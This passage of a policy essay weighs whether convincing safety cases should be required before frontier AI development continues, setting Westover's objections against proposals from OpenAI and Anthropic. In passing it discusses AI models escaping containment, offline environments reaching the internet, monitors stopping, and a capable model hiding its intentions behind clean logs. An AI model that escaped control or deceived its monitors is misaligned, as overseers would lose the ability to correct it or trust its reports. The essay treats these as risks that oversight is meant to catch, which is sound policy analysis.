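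OpenAI's engineers probably understood the containment system better than anyone else, so excluding them from the decision would make little sense. But the company also had a strong reason to want training to resume. A simple improvement would be for an outside team, which would need a lot of access, to run at least one of the final tests and publish the result before the restart. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that legislation provide for embedded evaluators with employee-like access. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses this proposal in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

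### The case for making safety cases a condition of progress

Some people would go further and require a convincing safety case before development or deployment can continue. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, describes the usual form of this proposal before arguing against it. Before deploying a model, a company would have to argue convincingly that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors were not convinced, the company would have to halt development until it had addressed their concerns.

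This rule is attractive because regulators don't have to prove that a model is dangerous, which may be impossible before it has done any damage. The rule can also last longer than a list of required tests. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations or safeguards future models will need, so its recommendations for the whole industry ask developers for strong arguments. It thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. A company also learns what to fix when its argument is rejected. After the September incident, for example, OpenAI had to restore confidence in its containment, which is a more useful target than waiting a fixed number of weeks.

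A common rule would also make it easier for any one company to stop. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants developers to show that their safeguards are adequate at each of a series of capability thresholds before going further. The first check would focus on how well people can monitor a model. The proposal doesn't yet define the threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass. In Mowshowitz's paraphrase in *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says the company will hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but that enforcing commitments to formal safety standards requires international coordination.

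### Westover's objections

Westover's most basic objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model that is capable enough to be dangerous. A defender can answer that the rule is meant to stop such models when nobody can make that case. The RobotCorp exercise, for example, ended without a case for deployment.

Westover expects real decisions to go differently. Without a mature science of risk assessment, auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements about complicated arguments while under great pressure to let progress continue. They might treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety. Dangerous development would then probably continue "with a stamp of approval". RobotCorp is weak evidence against this prediction because it is fictional and nobody lost money when permission was refused. The defender's answer works only if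 real auditors can refuse permission without losing their income or access.

Live evidence is a much better reason to withdraw permission than to grant it. It would help with the parts of the argument that don't need a mature science. An auditor can tell that an offline environment has connected to the internet, or that a monitor has stopped, without a theory of how AI models form goals. If everyone has agreed beforehand that such an event suspends permission, the company can't reopen the question when it happens. This reduces the influence of commercial pressure, provided that the auditor receives the data directly. But live evidence makes little difference to the claim that a highly capable model isn't hiding its intentions, because an honest model and a successful deceiver would both produce a log with no warning signs.

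The other major objection is that blocking deployments may come too late. Westover compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work less well than expected. Even a perfect method for identifying dangerous deployments would not solve this, because deployment isn't the only source of danger. A thief could steal a powerful model, or the methods for making one, from a company that never released it. Rivals will also find a promise to stop in the future hard to believe, whereas slowing down now is a visible sacrifice.

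A defender could move the checkpoint earlier, as OpenAI's training guidelines do, and require the safety case to cover theft. They could also build in a margin. If it takes six weeks to halt a project safely, the checkpoint has to come at least six weeks before the danger. But placing it there requires an estimate of when the danger will begin, and Westover thinks nobody can make that kind of estimate reliably. Live measurements during training can show how quickly a model is improving, but not at what level it becomes dangerous, and they can't recover a stolen algorithm.

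Westover also warns that the rule would discourage companies from deploying models externally or giving them tests in which they might misbehave, such as cybersecurity evaluations. The public would then know less about what the models can do. A partial remedy is to apply the rule to internal use too and treat a missing test as a failed claim, so that a company would gain nothing by skipping tests. The company might still choose easy tests, so the auditor would need a say in choosing them.

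Long pauses could also delay the benefits of AI or let an adversary build powerful systems first, though Westover considers these risks less serious. Westover argues that the United States is several months ahead of China, and that the lead is larger than it looks because much Chinese progress builds on American work.

As a stopgap, Westover would prefer regulation that slows all American developers. It could ban the use of any model less than six months old for AI research and development, or limit the computing power that companies use for such research. The time gained would go towards better security, alignment research and a science of risk assessment, alongside negotiations for an international ban that would last until people know how to build powerful AI safely.

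An auditor can check a date or a computing budget far more easily than a safety argument, but such a limit applies equally to a company with excellent containment and to one with hardly any. A general limit could control the overall pace while safety cases determined what each company may do within it. Westover accepts that risk assessment should influence the pace, so the disagreement is mostly about whether safety cases alone can control it. Safety cases are not ready for that role while developers still describe them as an aspiration. A general limit would also give reviewers more time, which matters when a part-time review like the one of DeepMind's case takes three months.
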